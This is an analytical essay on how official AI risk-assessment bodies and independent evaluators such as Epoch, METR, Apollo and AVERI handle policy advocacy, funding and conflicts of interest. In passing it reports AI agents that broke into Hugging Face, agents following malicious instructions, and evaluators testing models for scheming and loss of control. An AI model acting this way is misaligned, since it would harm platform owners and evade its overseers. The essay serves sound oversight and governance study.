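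Being open about one's values, which Douglas and Betz both recommend in some form, may also reduce public trust. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who acknowledged their values tended to seem less credible. The effect depended on whether readers shared the values, whether the conclusion suited them, and whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. This isn't a reason to hide one's values, since readers may be right to discount a conclusion that depends on them.

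### Would AI experts fare the same?

Americans already have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (2025), which used surveys from 2023 to 2025, found that the difference came from a belief that AI research is causing unintended consequences. People's views of AI scientists were also less related to their politics than their views of the other two groups were. An AI expert who warns about unintended consequences would be repeating what many people already believe, so she might lose less trust than a developer who dismisses the danger. But if the public doesn't yet associate AI experts with a party, a partisan endorsement could come as a surprise, and *Nature*'s endorsement did the most damage when it was a surprise.

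The evidence gives an AI evaluator more reason to avoid endorsing candidates than to avoid endorsing a bill. A US charity can't endorse candidates, but a linked 501(c)(4) can. Voters who see that the two share a name and a director may not care which one made the endorsement, though none of these experiments tested that.

Nearly all of the experiments are about individuals. The main exception concerns *Nature*, but a journal endorsing a candidate differs from an assessment body recommending a safety law. An institution might lose more trust than a single scientist because a scientist can say they were speaking only for themselves. Or it might lose less, if it has a long record of accurate reports.

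The experiments are also short. Participants typically read one post, article or profile and answer questions immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts even a week. A real campaign goes on for years, and opponents respond to it. No company quoted Wilson's old posts to discredit his latest findings. Over years of such attacks, small losses of trust could accumulate, or people could get used to the scientist's views and stop reacting to them.

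An AI evaluator may care less about the public's trust than about the trust of a few hundred legislators, officials and their staff, whom these experiments did not study. These policymakers and staff can meet the evaluator, ask other experts about its work and watch its record over time, so one endorsement might matter less to them. But they also know who is lobbying against their bills. Members of the British Parliament mostly cited the Climate Change Committee to support positions they already held, which suggests that politicians may use an expert's work because it helps them, whether or not they consider the expert neutral.

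The experiments also don't test institutional separation. They compare scientists who advocate with scientists who don't, but an evaluator could also leave the campaigning to a linked organisation or an unrelated one. Researchers could test such arrangements by giving congressional staff from both parties the same report of a 5% risk of a hospital shutdown. Some would be told that the evaluator had taken no position on the outside-test bill, some that it had endorsed the bill, and some that its lobbying arm had endorsed it. If staff trusted the report equally in the last two cases, having a separate lobbying arm would not help the evaluator's credibility.

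## How do official AI assessment bodies handle policy?

The two international bodies that assess AI risk have promised not to recommend policies. Assessors that work more closely with a government have looser limits. The European Union's expert panel can warn a regulator about a particular model. The British and American institutes that test models belong to government departments that also make AI policy.

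| Body | Who chooses the people? | What does it produce? | May it recommend policy? | How does it handle conflicts of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair appoints the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel | A yearly review of research, with shorter updates | No | Companies and campaign groups may comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change |
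| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | A yearly report and shorter briefs | No | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Advice and alerts for the EU's AI Office | It may advise on enforcing the EU's AI law | Members must be independent of AI companies and publish their interests |
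| UK AI Security Institute | The government hires staff | Model tests and research | It advises ministers but does not regulate | Civil service rules |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government hires staff | Model tests and voluntary guidelines | It advises other agencies but does not regulate | Federal ethics law |

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for this report at a summit in England in 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it and agreed to supply the secretariat until the report had a permanent home, according to the UK government (2025).

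More than 100 experts, including a writing team of over 30, contributed to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, whose published membership list includes China but not the United States. Some nominees already advise their governments, such as Canada's chief science adviser. The nominees also promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's list of the panel's members, also titled *International AI Safety Report*.

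Governments have much less control over this report than over the UN climate panel's summaries. Their nominees give technical feedback but can't block a sentence. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, written for the first report, the chair has the final say over scope, choice of writers and wording. For the 2026 edition, the writing team has full discretion over the content, and the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it.

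The report makes no "specific policy recommendations", but much of it is about managing risk. It covers companies' safety practices, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. This can fit the mandate, because an honest broker also has to explain what each option would do.

The Safety Report also influences policy through its choice of subjects. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, partly because the new UN panel would cover broader concerns. A minister who reads only the Safety Report could easily conclude that the other problems matter less.

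### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created an AI panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel's work must exclude military matters. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to that used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

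More than 2,600 people applied. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 choices in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The objections had little to do with the panel's science:

- The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Its representative also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, as the Inquirer reported.
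- Paraguay also voted no, and Tunisia abstained.
- Ukraine abstained because it believed that the Russian member helped to manage a state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, which the founding resolution had left open. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries mostly got their way, and the United Nations says the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

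Candidates for the panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not specify when a member must step aside, or whether a policy commitment counts as a personal interest. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, though it suggested allowing a few people from industry into working groups.

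Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's first report a week after it appeared, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and did not publish members' declarations of interests. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The researchers stressed that they had found no evidence of improper influence. They proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules for recusal, and pooled funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular finding. One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

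*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. But a panel that publishes neither its members' declarations of interest nor its recusal rules will struggle to convince suspicious readers that its findings were unaffected.

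### Does the UN panel keep to its mandate?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, about three months after its first meeting. Most of the report describes evidence, but several passages come close to prescribing policy. The table lists suggested ways to make each point without doing so.

| What the panel wrote | What the wording takes for granted | A less prescriptive version |
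|---|---|---|
| AI systems exclude many languages and cultures, so "proactive investment is needed" | That including them is worth the cost | Without more investment, AI will continue to work badly in most languages |
| A UN-based forum is "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists | That its advantages outweigh its drawbacks | A UN forum would include every country but might reach agreement more slowly than a smaller group |
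| A "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures | That relying on only one of them would be unbalanced | Here is what binding laws and voluntary measures have each achieved |

The passage about a UN forum is the most awkward, because a UN panel is praising a UN solution. The panel also writes that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. Despite that hedge, Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* treats the fund as a recommendation, calling it the panel's "proposed response".

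Such passages are harder to defend because the UN's technology office, which has policy goals of its own, coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke says governments had been unwilling to give the office this job and had wanted a wider group of UN agencies to provide support. The panel has taken some precautions. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, and to the UN's university only for administration. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

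The Safety Report's executive summary has fewer problems of this kind. It states that risks "must be effectively managed" if AI is to realise its full potential, but leaves open how to manage them. It also warns that governments which act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the danger that the evidence will arrive too late. In the earlier example of two regulators, this would be like describing the harm from a missed danger but not the harm from a needless restriction.

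The UN panel's leaders went further when they presented the report. In a United Nations (2026) press release, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said the risks to societies, security and the human species "are too high". That is a judgment about risk management, not a scientific finding. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, urged leaders to act together "without delay". As a political leader, he may make such an appeal, but it appeared in the same press release as the scientists' findings, so a journalist could easily mistake it for the panel's advice.

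### What the Safety Report leaves out

A body barred from making recommendations can still face complaints about what it omits. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who co-founded the company Conjecture, complained that a 2025 update to the Safety Report left out human extinction and superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Leahy is among those who think that building superintelligence could kill everyone, so he considers it the main danger.

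The first update of that year, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), had the narrower aim of covering new capabilities and what they meant for risk. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report couldn't keep up with the field. A short update on recent developments doesn't have to discuss every possible danger, and there is less evidence about extinction than about, say, cyberattacks. But a government deciding how to prepare for a disaster also needs to know about dangers that are uncertain and very severe. The update could have included a sentence or two on how much experts disagree about extinction, without taking a side.

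The report has also drawn the opposite complaint. When the interim version appeared in 2024, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a short dissent calling the report's tone "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the writers found the right balance, since one of the critics could be correct. The dissent was useful because readers could see who disagreed and why. The UN panel's report gives less of this detail. It says that no member is expected to endorse every point, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it smooths over the disagreements instead of setting them out.

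### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio is an AI researcher and a winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. He chairs the Safety Report, and in March 2026 the UN panel's members elected him one of their two co-chairs. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI.

He has also campaigned for specific policies. In 2024, while leading the first Safety Report, he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models. In October 2025, a week after the first update appeared, he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, senior advisers to the Safety Report, signed the statement too. The first update may be the one Leahy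 accused of ignoring superintelligence.

Bengio tries to keep his role as chair of the Safety Report separate from his role as an AI researcher. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he discussed the 2026 report as its chair, then spoke as an AI researcher when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest". The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or anyone else who worked on it.

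The disclaimer keeps readers from treating the report as Bengio's opinion, but his opinion could still have affected it. The rules give Bengio, who wants a ban on superintelligence, the final say over how the report describes the danger of losing control of AI. Under the UN climate panel's rules, a chair could sign a call for such a ban in his own name, though with more caution than an ordinary author. IARC, the cancer agency, would bar him from chairing a meeting if it considered his position a serious conflict of interest.

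There are good reasons to keep Bengio in the job anyway. Britain knew his views when it chose him, and few scientists have the standing to bring so many experts together. The team also includes people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" and that many fears of superintelligence are misplaced. The National Academies would recognise this as balance, but neither man has the final say. Bengio could keep his job without giving up his opinions if someone else settled disputes over the passages closest to his campaigns and the report published the objections of any adviser who was overruled.

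### An expert panel that can alert a regulator

The EU's scientific panel can influence decisions much more directly. Under the 2024 AI Act, the European Commission selects up to 60 independent experts to help its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. They advise the office on testing methods and on which models count as especially risky.

The experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. If they learned that the hacking model from the earlier example could get past hospital defences, they would send the office the facts and their reasons. The Commission could then demand documents from the company and test the model itself. If it found a serious risk, it could order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

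An alert is a risk assessment with possible legal consequences. The experts don't have to say what the Commission should do. The US Congressional Budget Office is in a similar position, although the EU's alerts are weaker, because the law allows the Commission to act on one but does not require it to.

The Act is stricter about company ties than the UN resolution. Experts must be independent of every AI provider, so the four UN members employed by technology companies would be unlikely to qualify if their employers supply AI. Experts must also publish a declaration of interests and must not take instructions from anyone. The Act requires them to be objective but does not bar people who have campaigned. Past campaigning may matter more under the Act than at the UN, because a company facing an investigation would have a strong reason to search the experts' old speeches for signs of bias.

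### Does a technical mandate protect a body inside government?

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes test new models, often before release, for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Neither can stop a company from releasing a model, and both have relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. Their staff are government employees, so they are subject to the usual rules on financial interests and can't campaign against government policy as an outside scientist could.

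In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had seemed like a body that politicians could leave alone, since it had no power to regulate and belonged to NIST, a federal agency known for measurement and technical standards. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) says that the government dismantled the institute and turned its mission from safety to deregulation. It notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the earlier mission "censorship".

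Wallsten exaggerates the change, because CAISI still has to test models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the government also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Guarding against foreign regulation is a policy goal, and the body that measures the risks is now responsible for it.

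The new priorities soon affected CAISI's work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Officials had thus chosen which country's models to examine and which faults to look for, and a cabinet secretary then drew the policy conclusion. The measurements may still be accurate, and buyers of AI have good reason to want them.

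The British institute changed less. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Wallsten likens this to what happened to the American institute, but the British one kept testing models and provided most of the Safety Report's secretariat a year later. It also had £100 million, compared with the American institute's $10 million.

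A technical mandate seems to protect how an institute tests models better than it protects the choice of what to test. It may have helped CAISI survive, since a government that dislikes regulation can still use a laboratory that finds flaws in foreign models. But as with the Office of Technology Assessment, staying out of policy did not protect the American institute when political control changed. A law that fixed the institute's tasks and budget would offer more protection, because the government would need a majority in Congress to change them.

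The parent department also has its own decisions to defend. According to Tucker and colleagues, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. CAISI is part of that department, so if it had published test results that made the order look unwise, its staff would have been contradicting their bosses.

### The case for two international assessments

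Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, argued that no single body could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. Involving more countries slows the work down and widens the list of topics. Relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out much of what companies know. Letting governments negotiate the text creates the same trade-off that the UN climate panel faces.

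They therefore recommended two reports:

- The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the UN climate panel.
- Independent scientists would produce a narrow report on the most advanced systems at least once a year, with little input from governments and a permanent home outside the UN.

Two reports now exist, but the UN did not follow the plan. Its panel reports every year, and governments do not negotiate the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the discussion of risk and still fail to win governments' support. The UN's radiation committee works similarly, but it studies a much more settled subject and had only 31 member countries. The American vote against the AI panel suggests that leaving governments out of the drafting does not reassure all of them. But the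 United States has also left the UN climate panel, where it could negotiate every line, so a greater role might not have won it over.

The two assessments are also closely linked. Bengio helps lead both, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The panel's report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including on the dilemma over evidence. Pouget and colleagues thought shared experts would help the two projects coordinate, but warned against too much overlap. If both reports reach the same conclusion, a minister may think two independent groups have confirmed it, when the second group partly relied on the first.

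The Safety Report still needs a permanent home. Three candidates were considered. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had the most experience. The International Science Council was independent and global but had weaker funding. The network of national AI safety institutes was judged best able to withstand political disputes, partly because it focused on technical work, but within a year its two leading members had changed their names and priorities.

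### An institute far from the capital

Wallsten, who runs the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, draws a more radical conclusion from the changes at the two institutes. He proposes a new research institute that no government, university or company would control. It would have about 14 resident scholars and cost roughly $12 million a year. Donors to its endowment could never take their money back, so they couldn't threaten to withdraw it over an unwelcome finding. If the institute spent 4% of the endowment a year, it would need $300 million to start.

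He wants to put the institute well away from Washington and Brussels. He argues that employers in a capital expect researchers to network with officials, and that an institute there would become part of the world it is supposed to study. His models include the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and the early RAND Corporation in California, whose researchers helped develop ideas such as nuclear deterrence.

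The institute would study questions such as whether companies' safety promises change their behaviour and when regulation makes things worse. It would not test models, which Wallsten thinks would spare it from depending on companies for access. But it would then have to rely on other organisations to find out what the models can do, so it could not replace the bodies that assess AI risk. Its mandate would also extend well beyond estimating risk, to working out "whether, when, and how governance is warranted".

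Wallsten lists many objections himself. Existing bodies might do the job with better funding, several small institutes might be wiser than one, and clever researchers with no clear goal may study whatever interests them. RAND had great influence without democratic oversight, and he acknowledges that its faith in rational behaviour contributed to disastrous misjudgments in Vietnam. An endowment also doesn't remove donors' influence, because the founders choose the first board and decide what the institute will study.

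Distance can also make research less relevant, because scholars in New Mexico may not know what a Senate committee needs that week. Wallsten would hire a senior editor to help the scholars write papers that officials can read for themselves. He would also have outsiders judge the results. He thinks the institute should change its design or close if, after five years, its research has not influenced any decision by a government or a company.

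## How do independent AI evaluators handle advocacy and dependence on companies?

Some independent AI evaluators make no policy recommendations, while others work alongside groups that exist to campaign for a policy. But all the evaluators rely on AI companies for fees, free use of models or confidential information.

Four organisations cover most of the range:

- Epoch AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, tracks trends in AI and measures what models can do. It has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of its Mythos model.
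- METR, another non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.
- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. One of Epoch's co-founders, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start it.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants outside audits of the most advanced AI to become universal.

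| | Epoch AI | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recommend policies? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a central purpose |
| Do AI companies pay it? | Yes, for particular projects | No, but they give it free use of their models | Yes, for evaluations | It names no leading AI developer as a donor, but several have offered free use of their models |
| How does it limit conflicts of interest? | It seeks editorial independence and discloses research sponsors | It reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest | It recuses staff with a financial interest in the company | No donor provides most of its money |
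| Who decides what becomes public? | Epoch, except in some confidential work | METR, but companies can withhold confidential details | Apollo sets a level of secrecy for each project | AVERI publishes its own research |

### How far does each one go on policy?

Epoch AI has the strictest rule against advocacy. Its *For press* describes it as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit". It neither lobbies nor recommends policies, but it will explain what a policy would do. Its *Funders* gives the example of a rule that applies only to developers whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold. Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would affect, and point out that legislators will have to raise the threshold if they want to keep that number small.

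Suppose a threshold covers 5 developers this year, and Epoch expects it to cover 40 in three years because everyone is training larger models. Epoch could publish both numbers without saying which is better. This is close to Pielke's honest broker and shares its weakness, because Epoch still chooses which consequences to mention. A legislator worried about small developers with dangerous models would also want to know which of them a higher threshold would exempt.

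The rule binds Epoch as an organisation but not its staff. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch encourages staff to offer personal opinions, much as the UN climate panel's authors may campaign under their own names. The staff disagree about whether AI progress will be good for the world. Hobbhahn left to work on AI safety, while four others left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to help AI automate people's jobs.

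METR has policy staff and makes recommendations. Its *Updates* lists comments to several US agencies on their draft rules and plans. It also lists written testimony to the Senate in September 2026 by METR's president, Chris Painter, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of this counts as policy advice, because the agencies had asked for comments. But METR also tells companies what they ought to do. In May 2026 it argued that the whole industry should adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. METR was recommending work it does itself, although it doesn't charge companies for it.

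Notes on scientific communication by METR (2025) describe how it handled a result that its staff did not expect. In its study, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI tools. Many METR researchers thought that AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared, and METR had recently published evidence of rapid progress. It considered a headline about programmers overestimating how much AI helped them, because the evidence for the overestimate was stronger. But METR decided that this would not do justice to the slowdown it had measured, and built the title of its main chart around the slowdown.

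Heather Douglas suggested judging experts by how they respond to new evidence, and METR did well on that test in this case. It wrote that "advocacy-shaped" communication can have a place, but that it generally puts accuracy first even when this reduces its influence. Putting accuracy first would be harder for an organisation trying to pass a bill.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research promises close contact with governments and policy proposals that are "justifiable" and derived from its research. The norms include no rule on whether the people who test a model may also write proposals for regulating it.

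AVERI openly campaigns for outside auditing, which its co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, calls a "no-brainer". In *The Launch of AVERI*, he suggests that to encourage it, insurers could consider audits when they set prices, governments could require audits of the AI they buy for health care or defence, and the law could protect auditors whose findings companies dislike. He also wants a body to check the quality of audits, modelled on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

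AVERI mostly leaves auditing to others, so it comes closest of the four to institutional separation. If an auditor concluded that the hacking model from the earlier example was safe, AVERI would lose nothing, because it campaigns for audits regardless of what they find. But it also plans to run some pilot audits. A pilot that found nothing useful would weaken the case for universal audits, so it would be better if someone else judged whether the pilots worked.

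### Fees, free models and shares

Apollo generally charges a market price for its evaluations, because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. It accepts no payment that depends on the result, and no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Like the US law on government advisers, this rule applies to financial interests but not to opinions.

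These rules address financial pressure from the current contract better than the pressure to win future ones. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $500,000 for each of four evaluations a year. No single payment depends on the findings, but a harsh first report could cost the evaluator $1.5 million if the company takes the other three elsewhere. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. If it takes on investors, they may want it to keep its customers.

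METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no money from AI companies. It relies on donations and has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on how to assess loss of control. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of its funding. It now refuses all gifts from employees of the leading AI companies.

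METR refuses AI companies' money, which makes it less dependent on them, but they still give it a lot of free access to their models. METR could probably afford to pay for access to the public models, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that a developer doesn't want to share, so it still depends on the companies for that.

Epoch has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it uses the profits mainly for public research. Before accepting a client, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence.

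Most of Epoch's money comes from donors. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million that Epoch lists in donations of $70,000 or more. It also funds AVERI, which campaigns, whereas Epoch refuses to advocate. Coefficient Giving could influence Epoch without asking for a particular finding, because Epoch's staff know how hard it would be to replace this donor.

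Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains will give it more money when its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, since the shares would probably do well if AI advanced quickly, but it also gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures. Epoch discloses that it owns such shares. Readers could judge the conflict better if it also listed the companies and amounts, because a small stake in a broad fund matters much less than a large stake in a company whose models Epoch tests.

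AVERI's donors include current and former employees of the leading AI companies, but no current executives. Another donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that might benefit if AVERI persuaded insurers to consider audits.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's ban on policy recommendations did not prevent a dispute over its best-known work, FrontierMath. This benchmark, or standard test, consists of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps private. OpenAI commissioned and paid for it, but Epoch disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems.

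If a company has a private benchmark's questions before its models are tested, other people can't rely on the results, even if the company never used the questions. Sevilla acknowledged in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. This was also bad for OpenAI, because a real improvement in its models would have been harder to believe.

Sevilla said it was a mistake not to tell all the contributors about the funding. He promised that in future Epoch would tell every contributor about a benchmark's funding and name the funders when releasing it. It would also keep ownership of new benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, for example by publishing the problems or letting any company pay to use them.

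Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI. Its list of projects for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to unsolved problems, both with OpenAI. This is reasonable if the main fault was secrecy, since readers can now see the relationship, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a company should not fund the benchmarks used to test its own models.

### What METR accepted in order to see inside the companies

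When Sevilla wrote his account, Epoch was considering whether to test models before their release. He worried that non-disclosure agreements would prevent Epoch from sharing what it learned. METR had already faced this problem, having done all its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to reveal its findings. It explained in 2024 that nobody should consider this work an audit, because it had been informal.

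METR later had much better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, along with confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential details it could reveal. It then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

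METR was frank about the concessions it had made:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting what they removed.
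- METR withheld some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
- It tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected both the project's design and smaller decisions made during it.

The right to leave silently is the most worrying concession, because companies with the worst results have the most reason to use it. If five companies take part in an assessment, two have serious security gaps, and one of those two leaves, the public report will describe gaps at one company in four (25%) instead of two in five (40%). Readers can't correct for this, because they don't know there was a fifth company. We can't tell whether any company left METR's project.

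Withholding the unflattering claims is easier to defend, because a careful scientist would leave out a claim that was both poorly supported and beside the point. But METR should apply the same standard to flattering claims, and it mentioned withholding only unflattering ones. If it was more lenient with praise, the report could slightly favour the companies even though every sentence in it was true.

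METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these concessions. It said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This is a fairly strong defence because METR had seen the removed information and could judge whether it mattered, though readers have to trust that judgment. METR also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public in future assessments.

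None of these concessions had anything to do with advocacy. If METR dismissed its policy staff and never testified again, it would still depend on the companies for access. It might even have less bargaining power, since a company may hesitate to turn away an evaluator that is willing to complain to the Senate.

Evaluators have since moved closer to the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading developers to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of continuous access that employees have. He committed Anthropic to doing so and compared the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR received this access the following month.

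The comparison between AI evaluators and bank supervisors leaves out the supervisors' legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to be a real check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Working inside a company would give METR better evidence, but it would also create more of these ties.

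*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends considering evaluator rotation in contracts because it can reduce the bias that comes from familiarity. However, each new evaluator has to learn how the company's systems work. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence.

### What does AEF-1 require?

Evaluators have also tried to agree on common rules. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Some of AVERI's staff helped to write it. Its main requirements on independence are:

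- The developer of the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and apply it.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. A checklist asks, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors.

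Apart from the ban on control, these requirements mostly rely on disclosure, so evaluators can follow AEF-1 and still have very different policies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which it designed to be consistent with the standard, allows donations from AI companies' employees. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. METR also used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report, but it would refuse those donations.

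Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, identifies several gaps in the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One is that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

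Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR. One person who worked on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR still answered no to the question about employment. METR did tell readers about the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures. The other example is a former OpenAI employee who contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, and whose recent job was missing from the report's AEF-1 checklist.

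AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor of the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator, though it would require the evaluator to disclose that the competitor owned part of it. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company Anthropic had invested in the year before, as one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may have sold its stake. But OpenAI might reasonably question the impartiality of a critical report from a company that its main rival partly owned. Under a stricter rule that two American heart associations use for their guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

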